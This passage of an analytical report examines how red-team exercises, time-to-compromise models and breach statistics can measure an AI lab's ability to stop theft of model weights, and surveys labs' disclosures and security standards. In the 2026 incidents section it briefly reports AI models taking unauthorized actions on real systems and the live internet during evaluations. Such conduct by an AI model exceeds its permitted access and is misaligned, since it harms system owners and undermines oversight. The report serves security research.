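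The trial did not produce a usable measure of effort. Students underestimated their hours and often left out planning. They worked on several attacks at once, so they couldn't say how long each had taken. Some ran password-guessing software on many machines in parallel, and Olovsson and colleagues had no good way to add computing time to a person's working time. Some students lost interest once they controlled the server, disappointed that it had been so easy. Because the attackers had mostly stopped by the last few weeks, a survival curve would have made the system look strongly resistant during that period.

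The best-known evidence for a constant rate comes from *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997), in which Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson used data from intrusion experiments. They suggested that attackers go through three phases, first learning about the system, then trying standard attacks, and finally having to invent new ones. In the standard-attack phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, as a constant rate would produce. Jonsson and Olovsson expected breaches to be much rarer in the other two phases. This limits what a lab can do with the result, because an organization that has blocked the standard attacks will mostly face attackers who are inventing new ones.

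McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, turned such findings into a formula and applied it to an industrial control system. In their model, an attacker who has a ready-made attack program for one of a component's known flaws needs one day. An attacker who has to find or write a program needs 5.8 days for each flaw tried. If none of the known flaws is usable, the attacker waits for a new one. An expert who faces v known flaws has a program ready with probability

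1 − e^(−450v/9447)

because the model gives experts 450 programs and the catalogue of flaws had 9,447 entries. The weakest component had 19 known flaws, so an expert had a 60% chance of needing one day and a 40% chance of needing 5.8, or 2.9 days on average.

Repairs then removed 86% of the flaws in the whole system. But the weakest component still had 11 of its 19 flaws, and the expert's time rose only to 3.8 days. Counting the repairs would have made the improvement look much bigger, which is a good reason to try to estimate time.

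McQueen and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers are shaky. They took the one-day figure partly from Jonsson's experiments, where pairs of attackers needed about four hours per breach. It was unclear whether that meant four hours in total or each, so they chose eight hours "somewhat arbitrarily". They based their estimate of what less skilled attackers could do on one expert's opinion of 20 flaws.

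The estimate for a component with no known flaws also seems to contain a mistake. New flaws appear every 30.4 days on average. In the model, an expert waits half that time for a flaw and then spends 5.8 days writing a program to exploit it, for a total of 21 days. But flaws in the model appear at random at a constant rate, so the average wait is the full 30.4 days, however long ago the last flaw appeared, and the total should be about 36 days. Halving the interval would be correct if flaws appeared on a regular schedule.

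Hannes Holm tested the assumption of a constant rate on much more data in *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014), which covers intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. The log-normal distribution fitted the time between intrusions significantly better than the exponential did, and the Pareto distribution fitted the time to the first intrusion significantly better. Under a Pareto distribution, the longer a computer has gone without an intrusion, the less likely it is to have one in the next week.

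This pattern can appear even if each computer has a constant rate of intrusion. Suppose intruders break into half of the computers at a rate of 0.2 per week and the other half at 0.02. The average rate starts at 0.11. After 20 weeks, intruders have broken into nearly all of the weaker computers, and the average rate among computers they haven't broken into is 0.025. Holm's data also measure calendar time and include only detected intrusions, so they can't show how much effort the attackers spent.

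If red teams are a similar mixture, with some knowing a way into Merrow and others not, 40 weeks without a success are more reassuring than a constant rate implies. They are less reassuring than that if success depends on long preparation. Merrow would need dozens of successes to tell which is closer to the truth, and it would need to fix its security long before it had that many.

### Steps and tokens

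Effort is easier to record when the attacker is an AI model, because software can count the tokens (small pieces of text) that the model reads and writes. AISI plots the number of steps a model completes on a simulated network against the number of tokens it uses. On the 32-step company network, Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Opus 4.6 never took over the whole network, so a score based on success alone would have rated it the same as much weaker models.

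But an average number of steps doesn't show how much the runs varied or how hard each step was. The three runs in which Mythos took over the whole network account for about 80% of its lead over Opus 4.6, and its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps. The steps probably also differ in difficulty, so a model that gets from step 16 to step 22 may have overcome one big obstacle or six small ones. On AISI's network with industrial equipment, Mythos at first got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its low score there didn't show how well it could attack the equipment.

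Most of these runs were censored, because AISI stopped them at 100 million tokens while Mythos was still making progress. AISI expected it to get further with a larger budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the testing company Irregular, found more generally that larger budgets reveal higher success rates. An attacker willing to pay for a billion tokens may therefore do much better than a test capped at 100 million suggests.

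A low token cap can still be useful for comparing models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 16 minutes. Without the cap, the latest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a figure. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or longer.

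By December 2026, AISI's harder tests had also become too easy for the best models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards against hacking switched off, both models solved it in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organizations to revisit their risk assessments, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

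Success alone no longer distinguishes the two Astra models on this network, but the number of tokens each needed might. For any such result, the reason the other runs were not completed also matters, because a run that uses up its budget is a slow attack, and leaving it out would make the model look faster and more reliable than it is.

### The race against the defenders

A long time to objective helps only if defenders use that time. In *When to Invest in Security?*, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) study time-based security, an approach that compares the time an attacker needs with the time defenders need to detect the attack and respond. They looked for real examples in a public database of breaches. Of 1,795 incidents involving hacking or malicious software, 150 had an exact figure for the time to discovery, and the average was 198 days. Only five had an exact figure for how long the data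 took to leave, and those times ranged from two days to two months.

In those five cases the thieves generally had the data well before anyone noticed. That doesn't show that defenders usually notice too late, because intruders caught before they copy any data have no copying time to record. The average of 198 days is probably too low, since the database can't include breaches that nobody has discovered yet.

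A red-team exercise can record both times, including in the campaigns where the defenders win. Suppose a team would need four weeks on average to reach the weights if nobody interfered, and the defenders need two weeks on average to find the team and remove it. If both rates are constant, the attack succeeds with probability

(1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3

Either halving the defenders' time or doubling the attackers' time lowers this to 20%. Someone who ignored the defenders and treated each removal as an ordinary censored observation would calculate that the team succeeds in 95% of 12-week campaigns, which would be true only if the defenders never removed the team.

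Stealth makes time to objective particularly misleading. Suppose the team works more quietly, which doubles its own time to eight weeks but triples the defenders' time to detect it to six weeks. Its chance of success rises from 33% to 43%, even though its longer time to objective makes it look weaker. Noise had no consequences for the models on AISI's undefended early networks, and their step counts and token counts would probably be worse on networks where it did.

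### When time becomes the score

When a client judges its security by how long an attack takes, both the client and the testers may prefer a slow attack, because the client gets a better score and a team that bills by the week earns more. A deadline can also change how people work, even when no money is involved. Olovsson and colleagues at first gave their students no end date because they feared that a deadline would change how the students attacked. After about five weeks, so few students were active that the researchers announced an end date anyway.

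Slow work by the team does little to weaken the evidence from a success. If a team copies out Merrow's decoy after 12 team-weeks, that shows 12 team-weeks can be enough, and a faster team would have needed less. But slow work makes a campaign without a success much less reassuring, because 40 team-weeks of half-hearted work may be equal to only 20 at full effort.

Even when hours are recorded accurately, attackers with different skills and tools get different amounts done in the same time. In the Swedish trial, one student had to search the manuals for the restart trick that others already knew, and took much longer to carry out the same attack. A team with a strong AI model can now cover far more in a week than a team could a few years ago. Recording the cost helps a little, since money is a common unit for human and AI attackers, but prices change and skilled attackers can do more with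 the same budget.

The stage a team reaches is a more reliable measure than the others. It doesn't depend on how anyone counts hours, and a team can't pretend to have copied a file it never reached. It also shows how often each layer of the defence faced an attack. Suppose that in ten campaigns, six teams get into Merrow's network, two of those reach the storage servers and neither copies out the decoy. The controls on copying have held twice, and the 95% upper limit on the chance of getting past them is 78%. To test those controls more often, Merrow could start some campaigns at the storage servers.

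Time to detection is also worth keeping as a measure, provided that the defenders had no notice and everyone agrees beforehand on what counts as a detection. It is most useful when reported with the stage the team had reached, because detecting a team before it gets to the storage servers is worth much more than detecting it afterwards. A rate per team-week is useful for comparing campaigns of similar length by similar teams, but not for predicting what an attacker who put in five times the effort would do.

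Merrow could discourage slow work by paying a fixed fee with a bonus for early success. But the bonus should also depend on the team staying undetected, or the team may rush and make more noise than a real thief would.

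## Do organizations that do well in tests suffer fewer breaches?

A university can check its entrance exam by seeing whether applicants with better marks go on to get better degrees. Psychologists call this predictive validity. A red-team test would have it if organizations with better results later suffered fewer breaches than others of the same size and sector that faced as many attacks. If the comparison ignored these differences, a bank could look worse protected than a museum just because it faces more attacks. The test should also predict breaches better than size and sector alone, which anyone can look up for free.

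Nobody appears to have published a comparison of organizations' red-team or penetration test results with the breaches they suffer. The nearest evidence is on whether organizations that run tests at all, or that score well on cheaper measures of security, suffer fewer breaches.

### Holding tests and doing well in them

Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, compares its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. Its *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that organizations that regularly practise responding to a breach are 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) says these exercises include red-team tests, but Marsh's announcement mentions only response drills and tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary breach. The finding is about holding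 exercises, so it doesn't show whether organizations that do well in them suffer fewer breaches.

The effect is also small. If 2.35% of organizations without exercises had an event each year, a 13% reduction would prevent about three events per 1,000 organizations.

Marsh thinks exercises lead organizations to improve their other protections, but organizations that hold drills may also be better run to begin with. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews 18 studies that link security measures to real incidents, and one of them illustrates this. Among ransomware victims, 69% of those that used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those that didn't. Multi-factor authentication doesn't restore encrypted files, so it was probably a sign of a well-run organization that could recover in other ways.

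Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, an earlier study, found larger effects. Organizations that didn't send their own staff fake phishing emails at least once a year were 1.76 times as likely to have a claim or report an incident as those that did. For organizations without software that enforces secure settings, the ratio was 5.58. But only 4% of organizations lacked that software, so the ratio may reflect very few incidents. If 1,000 organizations had answered and 2% of the 960 with the software had an incident, a ratio of 5.58 would mean only four or five incidents among the other 40.

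The study analyzed each measure separately, so a ratio may partly reflect other measures that the same organizations had. The organizations also reported their own security measures, and those that want insurance have a reason to make their security sound good. Marsh has an interest in the results because it sells insurance and advice on qualifying for it.

### Ratings based on scans from outside

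Bitsight and similar companies scan the parts of an organization's network that are visible from the internet and turn the findings into a rating. Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* compares Bitsight's ratings with insurance records, as does *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) by Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers. *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (Choi and Johnson, 2021) compares ratings with the data breaches that US hospitals must report to the government.

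| Study | Sample | Result | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh McLennan | 12,000 organizations, 2018–2021 | The lowest-rated were 4.8 times as likely to have an incident as the highest-rated | Marsh sells insurance, and Bitsight sells the ratings |
| Gallagher Re | 62,000 companies, more than 1,000 claims | The worst fifth were 3.17 times as likely to claim as the best fifth | Gallagher Re sells insurers tools that use such data |
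| Choi and Johnson | 588 hospitals, of which 257 had a breach | An extra 100 points went with 45% lower odds of a breach | University researchers, but Bitsight supplied the ratings |

The hospital study is the most careful of the three. Choi and Johnson matched hospitals on features such as size, revenue and ownership, then compared each hospital's better-rated years with its worse-rated ones. They used only ratings from before a breach, which matters because Bitsight counts past breaches in its ratings. But many reported hospital breaches involve lost equipment or careless staff, which a red team doesn't test.

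The study's estimates of absolute risk, such as a 49% chance of a breach at a rating of 300, don't apply to hospitals in general. Choi and Johnson chose hospitals that had suffered breaches, so breached hospitals make up 44% of the sample, compared with about 5% of the 4,800 hospitals they started from. This selection affects comparisons of odds much less.

Even when ratings are strongly related to incidents, they can be a poor predictor of whether a particular organization will have one. If 2% of the highest-rated organizations have an incident in a given year, a ratio of 4.8 means that about 10% of the lowest-rated do and the other 90% do not.

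Ratings also seem to be better at identifying very poor security than excellent security. Gallagher Re found that companies with the best visible protections made about as many claims as companies with good ones. A leading AI lab probably falls in the range where ratings barely distinguish between organizations. Gallagher Re's *Can scanning technologies predict claims?* (2023) found that revenue and industry predicted claims better than anything in the scans, and that five rating companies often disagreed about the same organization.

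Auditors' reports are somewhat more like tests, because an outsider looks inside the company. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) compares breaches at US companies with the reports on internal controls that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires. It concludes that stronger controls probably matter and that size has only a weak effect. Companies covered by the act are mostly large, which leaves less variation in size to study and may explain why the result seems to conflict with Gallagher Re's finding on revenue.

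The correlations in this evidence don't necessarily show what causes breaches. For example, Gallagher Re found in 2024 that companies whose internet addresses Bitsight had checked partly by hand were more likely to make a claim, whatever their revenue. The checking can't have caused the claims. Perhaps Bitsight looks more closely at prominent companies, which attackers also notice. An insurer can use such a correlation to set prices without knowing the cause, but a company wouldn't become safer by avoiding these checks.

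### How good results can go with more breaches

In *SoK*, a review of research on measuring cyber risk, Woods and Böhme (2021) show that simple comparisons can make security look harmful, because organizations that spend more on it or install more updates can have higher rates of compromise. *STRisk* (2024) cites earlier work that found the same pattern for investment in IT security. Woods and Böhme find that measures of security do help explain who gets compromised once researchers account for how much attackers want to get in (threat) and how much there is to attack (exposure).

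Suppose 1,000 banks each face ten attack campaigns a year and 1,000 museums each face one. In both sectors, a campaign succeeds 2% of the time against organizations that did well in a red-team test and 4% of the time against those that did badly. But 80% of the banks did well, compared with 20% of the museums.

| | Breached within a year, did well in the test | Breached within a year, did badly in the test |
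|---|---|---|
| Banks | 18% of 800 | 34% of 200 |
| Museums | 2% of 200 | 4% of 800 |
| All organizations | 15% | 10% |

In each sector, organizations that did well in tests suffered about half as many breaches as the others. When the sectors were combined, the organizations that did well suffered 50% more breaches than the others, because most of them were banks, which were breached more often than organizations in other sectors. Comparing organizations that run tests with those that don't could mislead in the same way, since heavily attacked organizations have more reason to run them.

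Exposure can matter far more than security. Woods and Seymour describe a study of web-hosting companies in which the number of addresses and websites a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of security measures explained only another 3%.

If criminals avoid well-protected organizations, comparing organizations that were attacked equally often leaves out the attacks that good security deterred. In that case, the comparison understates how much good security lowers the probability of a breach, although it is still the right comparison for judging whether a test measures p.

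Better-protected organizations may also notice more of their breaches. Suppose intruders get into 10% of well-protected organizations and 20% of poorly protected ones, and the first group discovers 90% of its breaches while the second discovers 30%. The recorded breach rates would then be 9% for the well-protected group and 6% for the poorly protected one. Insurance claims partly avoid this problem because ransomware gangs announce themselves, but a lab may not notice when a thief copies its model weights.

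Tests also change the risk they are supposed to predict, because they lead to repairs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends attack-based tests for AI companies and says they should produce prioritized advice on repairs. Suppose a red team gets into 100 of 200 organizations. Those 100 face a 20% chance of a breach in the coming year, and the others face 8%. If repairs lower the first group's chance to 8%, the test will have prevented about 12 breaches, but it will look useless as a predictor because both groups will have the same breach rate.

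*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a similar problem with fake phishing emails. Employees get training because they clicked on one, so if they click again, the training may have failed or they may have been easier to fool from the start.

Insurance data may also leave out many of the weakest organizations, which would make security look less important than it is. Marsh McLennan notes that organizations without certain basic protections became more likely to be refused cover after ransomware attacks increased in 2019. Universities have the same problem when they judge how well an entrance exam predicts performance, because they never find out how the applicants they rejected would have done.

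### A study that would settle the question

A regulator could draw a random sample of organizations, including some that would never volunteer, and give each a no-notice red-team exercise with the same objective, time limit and grade of attacker. The regulator would assign the teams at random, so that banks didn't get all the best ones, and the teams would record the stage they reached as well as whether the attack succeeded.

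The regulator would then seal the results for a year so that repairs don't change the outcome, insurers don't adjust their terms, and investigators don't search harder for breaches at organizations that did badly. But testers who found a way into a hospital, for example, couldn't warn it. One compromise would be to tell organizations only about flaws that criminals are already exploiting, and to record any repairs. This would weaken the study somewhat, because the organizations with the worst results would probably improve the most.

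During the year, insurers or the regulator would record incidents under one definition, because existing data on incidents are inconsistent, as Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* points out. At the end, investigators would search every network for signs of intrusion, so that organizations with poor detection didn't appear safer than they were. The study should also count attempted attacks. *A New Approach to Quantifying Reducing and Insuring Cyber Risk* has already done this on a small scale, with data on weaknesses, precautions, attempted email attacks and breaches at just under 1,000 British firms. But its data cover each firm at only one point in time, so they can't be used to test predictions about later breaches.

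The number of organizations needed depends on the difference the study has to detect. Suppose 5% of those that do well in the test suffer a breach within a year, against 10% of those that do badly. The usual formula for the size of each group is

n = [1.96√(2P̄(1 − P̄)) + 0.842√(P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂))]² / (P₂ − P₁)²

where P₁ and P₂ are the two breach rates and P̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the study 80% power to detect a real one. With rates of 5% and 10%, n is about 435, so the study needs 870 organizations.

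The study could easily need more organizations than that. The two groups will be equal in size only if the attack succeeds in about half the tests. If the defence holds in just 10% of tests, the study needs about 2,600 organizations. The annual breach rate may also be lower than 5–10%. The annual incident rate in Marsh McLennan's insurance records was 2.35%, and telling a rate of 1.5% from one of 3% takes about 1,500 organizations per group.

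The Pentagon's assessments cost at least $400,000 each, so 870 of them would cost about $350 million or more. The same number of 16-hour runs by ARTEMIS, the AI agent from the university experiment, would cost about $250,000. A study using ARTEMIS would be affordable, but it would show only whether the results of AI attacks over a network predict breaches.

European financial supervisors may already have some of the data needed to answer this question. DORA requires financial firms to report major incidents and some of them to undergo red-team tests. Supervisors could check whether firms that did better in the tests reported fewer incidents afterwards. The result would be much less reliable than one from a sealed study, because the tested firms aren't a random sample and they repair what the testers find, but it would be more direct evidence than anything now public.

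### Why AI labs can't be the sample

Suppose three of six leading AI labs do well in a standard test and have a 5% chance of a breach each year, while the other three do badly and have a 10% chance. The chance that none of the six suffers a breach in the first year is then 63% (0.95³ × 0.9³). Collecting 435 lab-years per group would take 145 years, and the labs would have replaced their networks many times by then.

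With only six labs, even the clearest possible result would be weak evidence. Suppose the three labs that did badly all suffered a breach and the other three did not. There are 20 ways to choose three labs out of six, so if the test had no predictive value, three breaches would fall on those labs one time in 20. Including the opposite result, where only the three labs that did better are breached, raises the chance to one in ten, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

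Merrow's board would therefore have to rely on evidence from other kinds of organizations. In a study of 870 companies, most breaches would be by criminals looking for money. If companies with good test results had fewer breaches, the board would have a reason to trust a test that imitates criminals, but it would still have to assume that the same relationship holds for a state trying to steal model weights.

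## What is publicly known about security testing at AI labs?

AI labs disclose a fair amount about their security measures but very little about whether testers got past them. None of the disclosures described below includes a success rate for attacks on the lab's own systems. This limits what Merrow's board can learn from tests at other labs.

The word "red-teaming" adds to the difficulty, because at an AI lab it usually means trying to make a model do something harmful. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had achieved "world-class internal red-teaming", a goal in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which is a public list of dated goals. It had built an automated system that attacks the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system with people who had attacked the same filters for bounties. In all 24 comparisons, the system matched or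 beat the best human entry, and it took one or two days instead of weeks or months. The result is unusually precise, but it does not show whether a thief could copy Claude's weights.

### What the labs disclose

Anthropic says more about how it protects its weights in its February 2026 risk report, which lists ten notable controls in an appendix. For example, a second employee has to approve access to the weights, staff devices run only approved software, and limits on outgoing data make copying a file of several terabytes slower and easier to notice. Anthropic also tries to follow standards such as ISO 27001, under which auditors check how a company manages its security. The appendix contains no results from penetration tests or red-team exercises.

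Anthropic is fairly candid about which attackers its controls are not meant to stop. Its current protections, called ASL-3, first took effect in May 2025, as *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes. They do not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic says that defending against such insiders and against states would take more investment than it has made so far.

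OpenAI wrote in a March 2025 post, *Security on the path to AGI*, that SpecterOps, the testing firm quoted earlier, was running simulated attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. Google wrote in 2023 that its internal red team imitates attackers ranging from hacktivists to states. Meta promised in its February 2025 framework to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. In August 2025 xAI claimed that its security was enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. The companies may have disclosed more since.

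Blank cells in the table mark details that the company left out of the document in question.

| Document | Who tested | Objective | Duration | Notice to defenders | Outcome | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | | | | | | |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | SpecterOps | Corporate, cloud and production systems | Continuous | | | |
| Google, 2023 | Its own red team | Varies with the attacker imitated | | | General lessons | |
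| Meta, February 2025 | | | | | | |
| xAI, August 2025 | | | | | | |

Labs have a reasonable motive for keeping some of this secret. Anthropic redacts parts of its roadmap so that attackers don't learn too much about its protections, but shows the full version to its board and all full-time employees. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold the path a red team took, but a weaker one for withholding the number of campaigns and their success rate, which could still attract attackers if it were high. If labs published only the tests in which the defence held, the public record would understate how often attacks succeed, the opposite of CISA's advisories, which may favour long and successful intrusions.

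### Real incidents in 2026

Labs have been more open about some unplanned incidents. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations. The models were deliberately running without their safeguards against hacking, and a configuration mistake in a third party's test environment let them reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a case that Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. During one of the institute's own tests, Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet, which the institute had intentionally let it access.

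A lab's security record should include such incidents, but they can't be counted as red-team campaigns because no attacker was trying to reach the weights. Their rate is also unknown because the total number of evaluations is missing. Three incidents would be a rate of 1% in 300 evaluations but 0.001% in 300,000.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another incident, in which a few contractors at outside data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used the models for things outside their assigned work. They took no weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but by then the route had been open for several weeks. In a red-team exercise, those weeks would count as the time to detection and the 90 minutes as the response time.

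Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 risk report, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Neither term comes with a number, so the size of the increase is unclear.

### What could "likely" mean?

RAND's security levels have the same problem. RAND defines an SL3 system as one that can "likely" stop criminal syndicates and insiders, but gives no probability, time period or number of attempts.

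US intelligence agencies use "likely" for a probability of 55–80%, and the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses it for at least 66%. If RAND uses "likely" as the intelligence agencies do and applies it to each campaign separately, p for an SL3 lab is between 20% and 45%. Three independent campaigns would then have a 49–83% chance of stealing the weights at least once.

| Chance of stopping one campaign | Breach probability, 3 campaigns | Breach probability, 10 campaigns |
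|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 99% |
| 80% | 49% | 89% |
| 90% | 27% | 65% |
| 99% | 3% | 10% |

"Likely" could also express confidence in the system as a whole. An assessor might be 80% sure that a lab can stop every criminal group and think that, if it can't, any of them would get in. The breach probability is then 20% whether the lab faces one campaign or ten. A single red-team campaign in which the defence held would then be enough to show that the lab can stop every group.

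The definition of SL4 is even looser, because the system only has to be likely to stop *most* standard operations by leading cyber institutions. A lab could meet this definition with a 51% chance of stopping each of 51% of these operations and no chance of stopping the rest, which means it would stop only about 26% overall. RAND surely intended a higher standard, but the definition doesn't require one. RAND also says that the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 operations of this grade a year. If only five of them target an SL4 lab, and the lab has a 90% chance of stopping each one, the probability of a breach is 41%.

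Anthropic's goal for ASL-3, to be highly protected against "most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, also leaves the probability of a breach unspecified. Suppose 100 groups want the weights and a lab always stops 90 of them. If the other ten each make one independent attempt with a 20% chance of success, the probability of at least one breach is 89%.

RAND's most quantitative estimates are its ratings, from 1 to 5, of how feasible each attack method is for each grade of attacker. A rating of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. RAND's experts gave bribery a 4 for OC3, meaning they thought the most capable OC3 attackers would succeed with it 60–80% of the time against an ordinary technology company.

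RAND also used the ratings to decide which protections belong in each level. It generally adds protection against a method at the lowest level whose attackers have a rating above 1 for that method. The SL3 list can therefore omit protection against a method that works for OC3 attackers up to 20% of the time. If the eight methods that RAND considers feasible only for attackers stronger than OC3 each worked 5% of the time for OC3 attackers, and were independent, at least one would work 34% of the time. At 20% each, at least one would work 83% of the time.

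Those figures aren't estimates of p. RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain, and assumes a target with only SL1 protections. The experts also adjusted the lists for other reasons, such as the need for several layers of defence. So the ratings can't be used to work out what probability RAND means by "likely", though they show that its experts were willing to think in probabilities.

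A more useful definition would state the missing quantities. For example, a lab could define SL5 as an 80–90% chance of withstanding a top-priority state effort for two years. If the risk stayed constant, that would mean a 5–11% chance of theft each year and a 41–67% chance over a decade. People could then debate whether any lab meets that definition and whether it is strict enough.

### The tests RAND recommends

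RAND's lists for each level include security tests, and each level also requires everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Main tests | How often or how long |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | The lab's own security team looks for flaws | At least once a year |
| SL2 | An accredited outside firm reviews the system and carries out a penetration test | Before the lab considers the system secure |
| SL3 | The lab's penetration testers focus on the software that staff use to work with the weights. An elite outside red team gets the design, the code and employees' logins | Continuous for penetration tests, unspecified for the red team |
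| SL4 | The outside team has a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services. Software and people placed next to the weights try to get data out | Continual for the software, otherwise unspecified |
| SL5 | A dedicated team searches for zero-days that could affect the system | Unspecified |

SL2 also includes bug bounties and fake phishing emails. None of the levels specifies how many campaigns to run or how many may succeed. A lab could therefore run every recommended test, lose the weights to the testers every time, and still meet the testing recommendations for SL5. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so it may not have intended them for certifying labs.

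The software in the SL4 tests tries to copy itself and contact a server on the internet. It can run all year, which helps it catch brief accidental connections. It tests only whether the network is isolated, so it can't show whether an employee would carry a disk out of the building.

RAND also wants labs to have several independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed. It requires two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, RAND counts the whole system's security as having failed. A lab is therefore more likely to fail the tests than to be breached in a real attack. If an attacker has a 20% chance of getting through each of two independent layers, at least one layer fails its test 36% of the time, but a thief who has to get through both succeeds only 4% of the time. A reader who didn't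 know about the rule would think the lab much weaker than it is.

### The SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft of their SL5 standard in March 2026. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The standard is meant to defend against an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

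The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. It adapts selected parts of a NIST catalogue of security controls, and includes three main kinds of testing:

- The lab tests whether anyone can get data out of its protected systems.
- Developers test components and software, for instance for counterfeit parts.
- The lab checks a sample of AI chips before accepting them, to make sure that they keep the host computer out of protected memory and reject unsigned code.

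The draft has no separate requirement for penetration tests or red-team exercises. NIST's full catalogue includes them, and Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 will also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards, so later versions may add them. The draft also sets no minimum for how often a lab must test whether data can get out, and lets the lab choose.

The main protection against theft can be checked partly by calculation. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights, so that copying them would take too long to be worthwhile. The draft doesn't set the limit, but RAND suggests that it could be 5% of the weights' size per year for SL4. At that speed, a full copy would take 20 years. If the lab stores each weight in 16 bits, a thief could take a 4-bit version, which often works nearly as well, in five years. If a quarter of the 4-bit version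 were enough to be dangerous, the theft would take 15 months. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

A limit like this works even if nobody notices the thief, which is a big advantage over detection. Testers still need to check that the hardware enforces it and that data can't leave another way. For example, the draft allows larger transfers on encrypted disks, so a thief might try to steal a disk and its key. RAND's experts disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and too harmful to legitimate work.

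Under the draft, the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

### The EU code and California's SB 53

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to set a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state attackers from outside the company. The chapter lists ways to check that the protections meet that goal, such as outside security reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties. Signatories can use other measures if these achieve the same objectives. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined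 to sign.

The code doesn't set a maximum success rate for attacks. Developers send their detailed reports to the EU's AI Office, so officials may see test results that the public doesn't. Signatories also agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering. It doesn't require them to hold a red-team exercise or publish the results, and it allows redactions to protect cybersecurity. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights qualifies only if it results in death or injury, so a count of reported incidents would be a poor measure of how often thieves succeed.

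### Outside estimates of where labs stand

In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart said that none of this was public and presented it as a personal estimate, without test results. As a leader of the SL5 Task Force, Thiergart has unusually good contacts at the labs but also a reason to stress how much work remains.

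The estimate also seems to describe progress in implementing the measures RAND lists, rather than the chance that a lab would stop the attackers at each level.

The think tank IFP, which published Nevo's proposal for government red teams, looked at what companies had promised and criticized Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. It also criticized OpenAI for committing to no concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism more likely. Those plans may have changed, and a lab can be more secure than it has promised to be.

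Anthropic's own account of its limits is better evidence about one lab. Its February 2026 report does not claim protection against states that specifically target it, which suggests that Anthropic had not reached SL4. The report also does not claim protection against employees with access to systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so ASL-3 may fall short of SL3 in that respect despite the similar name. Anthropic nevertheless thinks the industry should aim higher. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's recommendations to other developers mention SL4 and protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

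Thiergart's estimate was about 18 months old by December 2026, and it could now be too high or too low. Labs have had time to add protections, but criminals have gained much better AI tools.

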